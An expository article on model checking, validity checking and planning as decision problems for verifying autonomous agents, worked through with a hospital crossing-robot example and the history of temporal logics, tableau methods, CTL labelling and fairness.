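# Model checking, validity checking and planning as decision problems for verifying autonomous agents

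## The three questions and the models they are asked about

Model checking, validity checking and planning are computational problems about systems that move from state to state. In model checking, the input is a description of one system and a logical formula, and the task is to decide whether the system satisfies the formula. In validity checking, the input is only a formula, and the task is to decide whether it is true in every system. In planning, the input is a system, a start state and a goal, and the task is to decide whether some course of action reaches the goal and, if so, to find one.

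These problems apply to autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions over time, such as a delivery robot in a hospital or the controller of a spacecraft. An agent like this keeps reacting to surroundings that its designers do not control, rather than computing one answer and stopping. Merz's tutorial *Model Checking* points out that describing the result a program computes from its input is not enough for such systems. Engineers can run the agent a thousand times, but those trials cover only the behaviours that happened to occur. A logical check covers every behaviour of a model of the agent, which is a stronger result, but one that holds for the model and not necessarily for the agent itself.

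### The crossing robot

For example, a robot carries medicine from a dock to a ward through a crossing that people also use, and a barrier can shut people out of the crossing. A state consists of the robot's location (dock, crossing or ward), the person's location (in the crossing or out of it) and the barrier's position (open or closed). There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, each written as a triple such as (dock, out, open).

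At each time step, the robot stays where it is, moves one place forward or back, or operates the barrier. During the same step, a person inside may stay or leave, and a person outside may enter only if the barrier was open when the step began. The possible combinations of robot and person actions give 70 transitions among the 12 states.

A transition system consists of a set of states, a relation that determines which states can follow which, and a list of the basic facts true in each state. Schmitz (2015), in *Basics of Model Checking*, also marks some states as initial. Merz adds names for the actions and requires every state to have at least one successor, so that the system never gets stuck. A system that halts gets a dummy step that changes nothing. A run is then an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the relation at every step.

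So far the robot may take any action. A policy picks an action for each state, which leaves only the person's choices open. The first example is a look-and-go rule that moves the robot forward if the person is out and does not use the barrier. From (dock, out, open), the robot drives into the crossing and the person enters during the same step, so the next state is (crossing, in, open). The rule, which many people would accept on a first reading, therefore allows a collision after one step, even though the person was out when the robot looked.

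Under the more careful barrier rule, the robot closes the barrier, waits until the person is out, crosses, and stays at the ward. The robot again starts at (dock, out, open). Because the barrier is still open when the first step begins, the person may enter while the robot closes it, so there are two possible successors, (dock, out, closed) and (dock, in, closed). In (dock, in, closed) the robot waits, and the person either stays, which leads back to the same state, or leaves, which leads to (dock, out, closed). Once the barrier is closed and the person is out, nobody can enter, so the only transition leads to (crossing, out, closed), and the only one from there leads to (ward, out, closed), which loops to itself. The whole graph has five states and seven transitions. The other seven states are unreachable, including both states in which the robot and the person share the crossing.

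### Two logics of time

A specification is a formula that states what the agent must or must not do. Linear temporal logic, LTL for short, extends ordinary propositional logic with operators for time, and its formulas are true or false of a single infinite run s₀s₁s₂… The definition goes by the structure of the formula:

- A basic fact p holds of the run if p is true in s₀; "not", "and" and "or" work as usual.
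- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds of the run that begins at s₁.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds of the run from some position k onwards, and φ holds from every position before k.

The other operators are abbreviations: F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ. The requirement that the robot never shares the crossing with the person is written G ¬(crossing ∧ in). The formula (¬crossing) U closed requires the robot to keep off the crossing until the barrier is down. Every run of the barrier rule satisfies this formula, but the look-and-go rule violates it.

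A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. Under the barrier rule, some runs reach the ward and one does not, so the system satisfies neither F ward nor its negation, G ¬ward. Schmitz therefore distinguishes the universal question (do all runs satisfy φ?) from the existential one (does some run satisfy φ?), and readers of the technical literature need to check which one a theorem is about.

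Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures. Its formulas are true or false of a state, and every temporal operator has a quantifier directly in front of it, either E ("on some path from this state") or A ("on all paths from this state"). EX φ holds in a state if some successor satisfies φ. EG φ holds if φ is true all along some path, and E(φ U ψ) holds if, on some path, ψ eventually becomes true and φ is true until then. The other operators can be defined using negation; for example, AG φ is ¬EF¬φ.

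Neither logic can express everything the other can. The CTL formula AG EF ward means that the ward remains reachable wherever the robot has got to, and no LTL formula can express this kind of possibility. Merz illustrates the opposite case with a system of three states in a row. In the first state p is true, and the system can stay there for any length of time, even forever. In the second p is false, and the system moves immediately to the third, where p is true and it stays forever. On every run p eventually becomes true for good, so the LTL formula F G p holds. The CTL formula AF AG p, which looks like a translation of it, fails because on the run that stays in the first state forever, a step to the second state always remains possible. No other CTL formula is equivalent to F G p either. This matters because assumptions such as "the person leaves again and again" have a similar form, and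 CTL cannot express them.

### One question of each kind

Model checking takes a transition system and a formula, and returns either "yes" or "no" with a counterexample, a run that violates the formula. The barrier rule satisfies G ¬(crossing ∧ in), because the robot is in the crossing in only one of the five reachable states, and the person is out in that state. It does not satisfy F ward. The counterexample starts at (dock, out, open), moves to (dock, in, closed) and stays there for ever, with the robot waiting at the dock because the person never leaves. The CTL formula AF ward fails for the same reason, but EF ward and AG EF ward both hold.

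Deciding what to do with that "no" takes judgement. Clarke and Schlingloff, in their 2001 handbook chapter *Model Checking*, regard a refutation as in some sense more interesting than a proof, because somebody then has to decide whether the run could happen in reality or comes from the way the model and formula are set up. If the hospital is willing to assume that nobody stands in a crossing for ever, it can add that assumption to the formula, and (G F out) → F ward then holds of every run. But the assumption is a claim about people, and nothing in the model supports it. In another quite common outcome, which Clarke and Schlingloff also list, the program runs out of memory or time and returns no verdict.

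Validity needs no robot. A formula is valid if it is true in every model and satisfiable if it is true in at least one. G ¬(crossing ∧ in) is satisfiable, as the barrier rule shows, and not valid, as the look-and-go rule shows. An example of a valid formula is

(G ¬(crossing ∧ in) ∧ F crossing) → F ¬in.

If the robot and the person are never in the crossing together, and the robot is in it at some moment, then the person is not in it at that moment. This follows without any facts about barriers or hospitals. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, one procedure can decide both validity and satisfiability. Satisfiability checking is also useful for testing whether requirements conflict before anyone builds anything. Suppose one department wants the robot to return to the dock again and again, G F dock, and another wants it eventually to stay at the ward for good,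 F G ward. Together with G ¬(dock ∧ ward), these requirements are unsatisfiable, so no robot can meet them, whatever its design. The last formula is needed because the logic itself does not prevent a robot from being in two places at once.

Planning takes a start state, a goal and a system whose transitions are labelled with actions, and returns a course of action or reports that none exists. The course of action may be a plan in the narrow sense, which is a fixed sequence of actions; a policy, in which each action depends on the current state; or a strategy, in which each action depends on the history observed so far. (Usage varies: Jamroga's *Easy Yet Hard*, a survey of complexity results, defines a "strategy" as a function from states to actions, which is a policy in these terms.) When every action has exactly one outcome, planning is closely related to model checking, because a plan exists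 if and only if G ¬goal fails, and the counterexample is the plan.

Because the person wanders, an action can have several outcomes, and "there is a plan" can mean several things. Suppose the robot starts from (dock, out, open) and must reach the ward without ever sharing the crossing with the person. A weak plan is one that can succeed. Driving forward twice is a weak plan, since the person may stay out of the crossing. A strong plan must succeed within a bounded number of steps. No strong plan exists here, because whatever the robot does first, the person can step into the crossing at the same time and stay there, and the robot then cannot cross without meeting them. A strong cyclic plan always keeps the goal reachable, and the barrier rule is one. Whether the delivery problem is solvable therefore depends on which of these guarantees the hospital wants.

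### Decidable, and at what price

Each of the three is a decision problem, a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs. A decision problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in the 1930s that no algorithm decides validity in first-order logic, the language in which mathematicians can state most of their theorems. Validity in LTL and CTL is decidable, and so is model checking for both if the system has finitely many states. Without that limit, model checking is undecidable in general, because a model with unlimited memory can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

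For decidable problems the next concern is cost. Complexity theorists measure the number of steps, or the amount of memory, that an algorithm needs on the worst input of length n, and sort problems into classes by how this quantity grows:

| Class | Problems that an algorithm can decide with |
|---|---|
| P | time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² |
| NP | polynomial time, given a correct guess (a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check) |
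| PSPACE | polynomial memory and no limit on time |
| EXPTIME | time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |
| EXPSPACE | memory 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |
| 2EXPTIME | time 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |

Each class contains the ones above it. For instance, PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomially many bits of memory has only exponentially many configurations, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and is looping.

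A reduction from problem A to problem B is an easily computed translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, so the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), in its 2021 revision, reports that P and EXPTIME are the only pair of classes along the chain from P to EXPTIME that mathematicians have proved different. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly everyone believes the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but no one has proved it.

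These results also describe the worst case, so a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to how hard it will be to verify a particular robot. According to the same entry, programs for propositional satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, quickly solve many instances with millions of variables but fail on some small ones.

### Why the same problem changes class

These definitions depend on n, the length of the input, which in turn depends on how the input is written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with factoring. Dividing a number x by every smaller number takes about x steps, which is linear in x but exponential in the number of digits needed to write x. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

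A model can also be written explicitly or compactly. An explicit model lists every state and transition, which for the crossing robot means 12 states and 70 transitions. A compact model consists of variables and rules, like the few sentences that introduced the robot above. If twenty people use the crossing instead of one, the description grows by one variable per additional person, all following the same rule, while the number of states grows to 3 × 2 × 2²⁰, a little over six million. According to Clarke and Schlingloff, a program in 2001 could explicitly list about one million. This growth in the number of states is called the state explosion. *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2002) describes it for systems made of interacting components, where the length of the description is the sum of the components' sizes and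 the size of the system is their product.

The complexity class of model checking depends on how the model is described. Jamroga reports that for an explicit model with m transitions and a CTL formula of length l, model checking takes time proportional to m × l and is P-complete. When the input is instead a set of concurrent processes, the same question about the same systems is PSPACE-complete. The systems are no harder to check, but complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, which is now shorter.

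*The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) recalls that satisfiability and model checking for LTL are both PSPACE-complete, the latter even when the model is explicit. This classification does not separate the effect of the model's size from that of the formula's length. On an explicit model, the time is proportional to the number of states and transitions multiplied by 2 to the power of the formula's length. Since practical formulas are short and practical models are huge, Demri and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to the model. With a compact model, the problem remains PSPACE-complete, but the time also grows exponentially with the size of the model's description.

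Polynomial memory can be enough to answer questions about a graph of exponential size. The simplest question is whether a system whose states are n bits long can get from state s to state t. If it can, it can do so in at most 2ⁿ steps. Walter Savitch's 1970 method tries every state z as a halfway point, testing first for a path of half the length from s to z and then, in the same memory, for one from z to t. After n halvings only single steps remain, and each level stores just a few states, so roughly n² bits suffice. The method is very slow because it keeps recomputing results it has discarded. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because a short list of rules can describe any machine with polynomial memory, and whether that machine accepts its input is then a reachability question about a compact model.

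Real systems often have few components. For a fixed number k of components, checking takes time on the order of nᵏ, which is polynomial but impractical for k = 20. Demri and colleagues looked for an algorithm in which k affects only a multiplying factor and not the exponent of n, and gave strong evidence that none exists for the main model checking problems. Similar difficulties arise outside temporal logic. Galperin and Wigderson (1983), in *Succinct representations of graphs*, studied ordinary graph problems with the graph given by a short description, and could find no nontrivial one that remained solvable in polynomial time.

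### The model and the machine

All these results concern models. A check proves a theorem about a model and a formula, and Clarke and Schlingloff say plainly that it does not prove that a physical system will do what people want. They compare this to civil engineering, where engineers calculate loads even though they cannot prove that a building will stand.

Merz's case study shows that a model can leave out a great deal and still be useful. It examines a protocol that two parties use to identify themselves to each other over an insecure network. To keep the model small, Merz allowed three participants, limited each honest one to a single session, and let the intruder remember only one message. The model checker SPIN found an attack in a fraction of a second, although the flaw had gone unnoticed for some 17 years after the protocol was published. After a repair to one message, SPIN confirmed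 all three required formulas, but Merz notes that this does not prove the protocol correct. The model excludes any attack that needs two overlapping sessions of the same party.

The crossing robot's model has the same weakness. It leaves out barriers that jam, sensors that miss a child, and people who climb over the barrier. If we add only the climber, as one more transition from (dock, out, closed) to (crossing, in, closed), G ¬(crossing ∧ in) fails in two steps. The proof of safety was sound, but it relied on an assumption about barriers that no algorithm had checked. Merz recommends reviewing the model against the real system, helped by sanity checks in which the model checker confirms that certain runs are possible. For the robot, EF ward is one such check, and it is necessary because a robot that never leaves the dock also satisfies G ¬(crossing ∧ in).

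## 1957 to 1985: planning and correctness treated as questions of validity

Early work on planning and program correctness often treated both as theorem proving. Researchers wrote the facts about a system as axioms and asked whether the goal or requirement followed from them. Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) described QA3, a program at the Stanford Research Institute that extracted plans from proofs in first-order logic.

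Green treated an action as a function that maps one state to another. In an introductory example, an object is at place b in state s₁, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d:

- At(b, s₁)
- for every s, if At(b, s) then At(c, push(b, c, s))
- for every s, if At(c, s) then At(d, push(c, d, s))

The planning question is whether there is a state s for which At(d, s) is true. QA3 answered it by resolution, which negates the statement to be proved and combines the negation with the axioms until it reaches a contradiction. If At(d, s) is false for every s, then by the third axiom At(c, s) is also false for every s. By the second axiom, At(b, s) is then false for every s, which contradicts the first axiom. To extract a plan, Green attached an extra term to the negated goal, and each step of the proof filled in part of it. The term starts as s, becomes push(c, d, s), then push(c, d,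 push(b, c, s)), and the final contradiction replaces s with s₁. Read from the inside out, the term gives the plan, which is to push the object from b to c and then from c to d.

A proof can show that a plan exists without providing a usable one. In another of Green's examples, action i takes a robot from a to either b or c, action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads from c to the goal. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer, "i then j, or i then k", did not indicate which would work. After Green added axioms for a test and a conditional, the prover could return a strong plan: do i, then j if the robot is at b and k otherwise.

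Because validity in first-order logic is undecidable, such a prover may search forever when no plan exists. QA3 stopped at a time or memory limit and reported that it had found no proof. Its success also depended on how people wrote the axioms. Several users wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and QA3 found no solution with many of their versions.

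### The frame problem and STRIPS

Green's axioms also had to cover everything that an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Axioms for the effects of painting and moving imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The obvious remedy is to add a frame axiom for each action and each property that the action does not affect. The crossing robot has four actions (stay, forward, back and operate the barrier) and controls two properties, its own location and the barrier's position. In five of the eight action-property pairs, the action doesn't affect the property, so even this small example needs five frame axioms. With M actions and N properties, the number is usually close to M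 × N.

Even with these axioms, Green explains, the prover must still prove every fact it needs at each state of each plan it considers. For the institute's robot, Green used one general axiom that every object except the pushed one stays where it is, but acknowledged that this is false whenever the pushed object bumps into another.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named this difficulty the frame problem. *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970) offered no solution and invited readers to suggest approaches. In classical logic, a new axiom never removes an old conclusion. Classical logic therefore cannot directly express a rule such as "nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does", because the rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. Logicians later developed systems that can express such rules, and according to the Encyclopedia, the technical problem is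 now more or less solved.

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, got round the problem by taking actions out of the logic. Their planner, also called STRIPS, stores each state as a set of formulas, and each action has a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list of formulas to add. For pushing object k from m to n:

- precondition: the robot and k are both at m
- delete: the robot is at m; k is at m
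- add: the robot is at n; k is at n

Everything else carries over to the next state, so STRIPS needs no frame axioms. It still uses a theorem prover, but only to find out what is true within a single state. A separate search moves between states. If the prover cannot prove the goal in the current state, STRIPS keeps the unfinished proof and looks for an action whose additions would let the proof continue. That action's precondition then becomes a subgoal.

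In one example, the robot had to bring three boxes together. STRIPS found a plan with four actions, whereas Green's program had solved only a simpler version that needed two. On three tasks in a building with four rooms and a corridor, STRIPS took between 66 and 123 seconds, and theorem proving still accounted for 73 to 85 per cent of that time. In one clumsy plan for reaching a high light switch, the robot climbed onto a box, climbed off, pushed the box to the switch and climbed on again.

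A STRIPS plan is a path through a graph of states, so finding one is a search problem. Researchers began to classify the difficulty of this problem in the late 1980s. This simplicity depends on assuming that each action has one outcome and that nothing changes unless the robot acts. Such a model cannot represent the person who wanders into the crossing. Without the person, the plan for the crossing robot is to drive forward twice, which is only a weak plan in the full model.

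### Correctness as validity

In the 1970s, researchers in program verification usually tried to prove that a program halts with the right output. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) pointed out that this leaves out operating systems and similar programs, which do not normally halt. Pnueli modelled a program as a transition system with one initial state, and noted that the same model fits programs that control robots.

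Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of requirement. An invariance holds in every reachable state. For example, two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time, just as the robot and the person must never share the crossing. An eventuality, written G(p → F q), means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later. For example, an operating system must eventually grant every request.

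Pnueli proved that an algorithm can decide whether any such formula holds for a finite system. To check an eventuality, the algorithm deletes every state where q is true, then searches the remaining states for an infinite run that starts from a reachable state where p is true. G(dock → F ward) fails this test under the barrier rule, because deleting the ward state leaves four states, and one of them, (dock, in, closed), has a loop on which the robot waits forever.

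For arbitrary temporal formulas, Pnueli reduced the question to validity. The idea was not new. As Vardi, in *From Löwenheim to PSL and SVA*, recounts, Church asked in 1957 whether a given circuit satisfies a given formula on all its runs (and, as a separate problem, how to construct a circuit from the formula alone). In 1963 Church observed that the circuit can itself be written as a formula. The same works for the barrier rule. Let a, b, c, d and e stand for full descriptions of its five reachable states:

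- a: (dock, out, open)
- b: (dock, in, closed)
- c: (dock, out, closed)
- d: (crossing, out, closed)
- e: (ward, out, closed)

The description of the system is then

D = a ∧ G(a → X(b ∨ c)) ∧ G(b → X(b ∨ c)) ∧ G(c → X d) ∧ G(d → X e) ∧ G(e → X e).

An infinite sequence of states satisfies D exactly when it is a run of the barrier rule. The system therefore satisfies an LTL formula φ if and only if D → φ is valid. The earlier check of the barrier rule implies that D → G ¬(crossing ∧ in) is valid and D → F ward is not. In CTL, the description must also guarantee that each possible successor exists, with conditions such as AG(a → (EX b ∧ EX c)).

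Pnueli's reduction was to monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can quantify over moments and sets of moments. Richard Büchi had found a decision procedure for this logic by 1962, but Vardi reports that the procedure's worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. A practical method therefore had to work directly on temporal formulas.

### The tableau method

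That method came from dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt proposed in 1976. Formulas of dynamic logic can name programs, whereas an LTL formula describes the runs of one system. The formula [e]φ means φ is true after every execution of program e, and ⟨e⟩φ means φ is true after at least one. In the propositional version, PDL, which Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner introduced in 1977, programs combine basic actions and tests through sequence (e;f), choice (e ∪ f) and repetition (e*). PDL can also express planning questions. For example, ⟨(stay ∪ forward ∪ back ∪ barrier)*⟩ward is true in a state if some sequence of actions can bring the robot to the ward, which means that a weak plan exists.

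Pratt found a decision procedure for PDL, and *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli, 1981) adapted it to UB, which is CTL without the "until" operator. The procedure tests whether φ is valid by trying to build a model of ¬φ.

1. **Negate the formula.** φ is valid exactly when ¬φ has no model.
2. **Collect the relevant formulas.** These are the subformulas of ¬φ, their negations, and the formulas needed to split each temporal operator into a part about now and a part about the next step. G p is equivalent to p ∧ X G p, F p to p ∨ X F p, and p U q to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)). The resulting set is the closure.
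3. **Form the candidate states.** A candidate state is a set of formulas from the closure that contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ for each ψ, and respects the logical connectives and the equivalences above. If it contains G p, for instance, it must also contain p and X G p.
4. **Draw the transitions.** There is a transition from s to t if, for every formula X ψ in the closure, s contains X ψ exactly when t contains ψ.
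5. **Delete the candidates that cannot work.** Delete any set with no successor. Also delete any set with an unfulfilled promise, meaning that it contains F q, or p U q, but no path from it reaches a set containing q. Each deletion may cut off other sets, so repeat this until nothing changes.
6. **Look at what survives.** If a surviving set contains ¬φ, then ¬φ has a model and φ is not valid. Otherwise φ is valid.

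The Fischer–Ladner closure is the equivalent of step 2 for PDL. If it contains [e;f]p it also contains [e][f]p, and if it contains [e*]p it also contains p and [e][e*]p. The process of adding formulas stops even though [e][e*]p is longer than [e*]p, and the number of formulas in the closure is proportional to the length of the original formula.

Branching logics are slightly harder to handle. A set that contains both EX p and EX ¬p needs at least two successors, and AF q requires q to hold eventually on every path. Ben-Ari and colleagues noticed that the surviving graph may not itself be a model, because it can contain a loop that a path follows forever without reaching q, even though the loop has an exit towards q. To obtain a model, they unwind the loop into several copies and make different choices in different copies, so that every path eventually takes the exit. Deciding satisfiability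 does not require carrying out this construction, because it is always possible.

### Three requirements that conflict

Ben-Ari and colleagues also avoid listing every candidate state. They start from the formula under test and branch only where it allows a choice, which makes small examples easy to do by hand. Suppose that a hospital has three requirements for the crossing robot:

- N: the robot is never in the crossing, G ¬crossing.
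- E: the robot is eventually at the ward, F ward.
- B: the robot is not at the ward before it has been in the crossing, ¬((¬crossing) U ward).

To see whether any robot could meet all three, we test whether N ∧ E ∧ B is satisfiable. Each requirement splits into a part about now and a part about the next step:

- N needs ¬crossing now, and N at the next step.
- E needs either ward now, or E at the next step.
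- B needs ¬ward now, and also either crossing now or B at the next step.

E and B each offer two choices, which makes four combinations. B excludes "ward now", and N excludes "crossing now", so one combination is left: {¬crossing, ¬ward, X N, X E, X B}. Its successor must contain N, E and B, the formulas we started with, so the whole tableau is a single state with a loop to itself.

No step of this loop contains a contradiction. The loop corresponds to a robot that stays at the dock forever, always postponing its trip to the ward. But E requires ward to be true at some point, and no state in the tableau contains ward. Step 5 therefore deletes the only state, so the three requirements are unsatisfiable.

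Any two of the requirements are compatible. Without N, the robot can drive through the crossing to the ward. Without E, it can stay at the dock, and without B, it can reach the ward by another route. Somebody who compared them two at a time would therefore miss the conflict.

### Small models and the cost of validity

The tableau method works because a satisfiable formula always has a model of limited size, which is called the small-model property. For PDL, we can take any model of the formula, even an infinite one, and merge the states that agree on every formula in the closure. If the closure contains n formulas, at most 2ⁿ states remain, and the formula is still satisfied. In CTL, merging states can create loops that make AF formulas false, but unwinding these loops still gives a model of at most exponential size.

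Leopold Löwenheim used a similar bound in 1915 to decide a fragment of first-order logic in which predicates describe single objects, not relations between them. Full first-order logic has no such bound, because some of its formulas have only infinite models. An example is the statement that "less than" is transitive, that nothing is less than itself, and that everything is less than something.

Given a bound on the size of models, an algorithm can decide satisfiability by guessing a model within the bound and checking it. Fischer and Ladner used this argument to place PDL satisfiability in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and they also proved that the problem is EXPTIME-hard. Pratt's procedure then closed the gap between these two bounds. It builds at most exponentially many sets and each round of deletions removes at least one, so it runs in exponential time without guessing,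 which makes PDL satisfiability EXPTIME-complete. CTL satisfiability is also EXPTIME-complete, and Allen Emerson and Joseph Halpern proved in the early 1980s that it is in EXPTIME.

LTL is easier because its models are single runs. An algorithm can guess the run one set at a time, remembering only the current set, the set where the final loop begins, and which promises the loop has fulfilled. This takes polynomial memory, and Savitch's method removes the guessing. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in the 1980s that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. Bauland, Schneider and colleagues recall in *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* that this result depends on which temporal operators are available. With only F and G, the problem is NP-complete.

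CTL* combines LTL and CTL by allowing any LTL formula after a path quantifier. For example, E G F dock means that on some path the robot returns to the dock again and again, which neither LTL nor CTL can express. Satisfiability for CTL* is 2EXPTIME-complete. Moshe Vardi and Larry Stockmeyer proved the lower bound in 1985, and Emerson and Charanjit Jutla proved the upper bound in 1988. For all these logics except LTL with only F and G, validity has the same complexity as satisfiability, because their complexity classes are deterministic and stay the same when an algorithm swaps its "yes" and "no" answers. For LTL with only F and G, satisfiability is NP-complete and validity is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

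The same requirement can take far less time to check in one notation than in another, even when the two notations have the same expressive power. Vardi points out that first-order logic over infinite runs can express exactly the same properties as LTL, yet deciding satisfiability for it takes more time than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Checking requirements before there is an agent

Testing the validity of D → φ is a roundabout way to check a system that already exists, because D contains the whole system and the tableau method may take time exponential in D's length. From 1981, most of the work on finite systems shifted to algorithms that can avoid this by searching the system's own graph. In *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, Pnueli expected that verifying really large systems would require combining such algorithms with proof.

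Validity checking is still useful before anyone has designed the agent, when there are requirements but no graph to search. The requirements are usually much shorter than a description of the finished system. Validity checking can show that every design must violate at least one of them, which no amount of testing on a particular design could establish. It can also find redundant requirements. If R is the conjunction of the existing requirements and R → φ is valid, then adding φ as a requirement changes nothing.

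The hospital cannot tell from the conflict alone which requirement to give up. In the example, B may just describe the floor plan, and E is the reason for having the robot. The mistake is probably in N, which may have been intended to mean that the robot must never be in the crossing at the same time as a person. Replacing N with G ¬(crossing ∧ in) makes the requirements satisfiable. This is easy to correct in a list of requirements, but much harder once engineers have built a robot that never leaves the dock.

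Passing the check shows only that some run meets all the requirements. In that run, the person may happen to stay out of the way, which the robot cannot ensure. No controller can therefore guarantee the corrected requirements, even though they are consistent.

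## 1981 to 1991: checking a given model instead of proving a theorem

In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France evaluated the requirement φ on the system's graph instead of describing the whole system by a formula D. Clarke and Emerson used CTL, while Queille and Sifakis, according to Vardi, used a logic of Leslie Lamport's whose temporal operators correspond to EF and AF.

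The idea met with little enthusiasm. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking: Algorithmic Verification and Debugging*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that logicians who studied programs were then working on satisfiability. Truth in a given model was part of the textbook definition of truth, and hardly anyone thought of it as a research problem. Some colleagues found the work "disorienting", and many doubted it could succeed in practice.

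### Labelling the states

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave the standard algorithm for CTL model checking. It labels each state with the subformulas that are true there, working from the innermost subformulas outwards so that the labels for shorter subformulas are in place before it reaches the longer ones that contain them.

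- **A basic fact** comes from the model's own list.
- **¬ψ and ψ ∧ χ** depend only on the labels that the state already has.
- **EX ψ** goes on every state with a successor labelled ψ.
- **E(ψ U χ)** goes on every state labelled χ. The algorithm then follows the transitions backwards and adds the label to each predecessor labelled ψ, until it finds no more.
- **A(ψ U χ)** also goes on every state labelled χ. A state labelled ψ receives it once all its successors have it.

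The barrier rule's graph has the states a (dock, out, open), b (dock, in, closed), c (dock, out, closed), d (crossing, out, closed) and e (ward, out, closed). Its transitions are a→b, a→c, b→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→e. EF ward is short for E(true U ward), and AF ward for A(true U ward), so both labels start at e and spread backwards:

| Round | States labelled EF ward | States labelled AF ward |
|---|---|---|
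| 1 | e | e |
| 2 | d, e | d, e |
| 3 | c, d, e | c, d, e |
| 4 | a, b, c, d, e | c, d, e |

In the fourth round, a and b receive EF ward because each has c as a successor. Neither ever receives AF ward, because b is a successor of both and would already need the label in order to get it. AF ward is therefore false at the start.

AG EF ward is short for ¬EF ¬EF ward. Every state has the label EF ward, so no state can reach one where EF ward is false. AG EF ward is therefore true in every state.

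Working in rounds is simple but inefficient. Each round may go over the whole graph, and there may be as many rounds as states, so Clarke and Emerson's original bound grew with the square of the model's size. Clarke and colleagues reduced the bound to linear. For A(ψ U χ) they used a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up. Starting from a, the search for AF ward goes to b and then returns to b, so it has found a cycle on which the robot never reaches the ward. It can then reject both b and a immediately.

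Each subformula now takes a single pass over the states and transitions, which is 5 + 7 = 12 steps for this graph. A formula has as many subformulas as symbols, so the total time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. When written out, AF ward has three symbols and takes about 36 steps, and AG EF ward has seven and takes about 84. Doubling the size of the model doubles the number of steps, whereas doubling the length of D can square the running time of the tableau method.

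The group's program, EMC, was in operation from January 1982 and could check systems with several hundred states in seconds. Clarke and colleagues thought the method might be useful for up to a few thousand states. At first EMC output only "true" or "false". Michael Browne added counterexamples to a successor program in 1984, and according to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, some people now use model checking for these alone. Clarke and Schlingloff also point out that when a design changes, the user just runs the program again, whereas a proof may need new ideas.

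### Fairness

The hospital's assumption G F out, that the person is out infinitely often, is a fairness assumption, meaning that it excludes runs on which something is put off forever. CTL cannot express such assumptions, so Clarke and colleagues kept its syntax but changed the meaning of A and E to cover only paths on which every condition in a given list holds infinitely often.

The algorithm finds fair paths using strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. Any infinite path through a finite graph eventually stays within one component. A state therefore has a fair path starting from it exactly when it can reach a component that contains a cycle and, for each fairness condition, at least one state where that condition holds.

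For AF ward, the algorithm deletes the ward state e and looks for such a component among a, b, c and d. The only cycle left is the loop at b, where the person is in the crossing, so the component fails the condition "out". No fair path avoids the ward, so AF ward is now true in all five states. Adding the fairness conditions multiplies the running time only by the number of conditions.

Clarke and colleagues tested the method on the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender and a receiver exchange messages over a channel that can lose or garble them. The sender attaches a control bit to each message so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. The model had 251 states, and three formulas required that sending and receiving alternate and that the receiver get the bit that was sent. All three were false at first, because the channel might destroy every retransmission of a message. They became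 true after the researchers added the conditions that the sender moves on to a new message infinitely often and the receiver accepts one infinitely often.

Those conditions already imply that messages keep getting through, so the check mainly establishes that they arrive in the right order and with the right content. This is still worth knowing, since people had previously proved it by hand, but a reader who saw only the three "true" verdicts would overestimate what the protocol guarantees on a bad channel.

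A careless assumption can make the check useless. Suppose the hospital also assumes that the robot is at the dock infinitely often, perhaps because this was true of its old robot. The graph's only cycles are the loop at b, where the person is never out, and the loop at e, where the robot is never at the dock. No path is fair under these assumptions, so every formula that begins with A is true, including both AF ward and AG ¬ward. The algorithm already computes which states have a fair path, so a user can easily check for this mistake.

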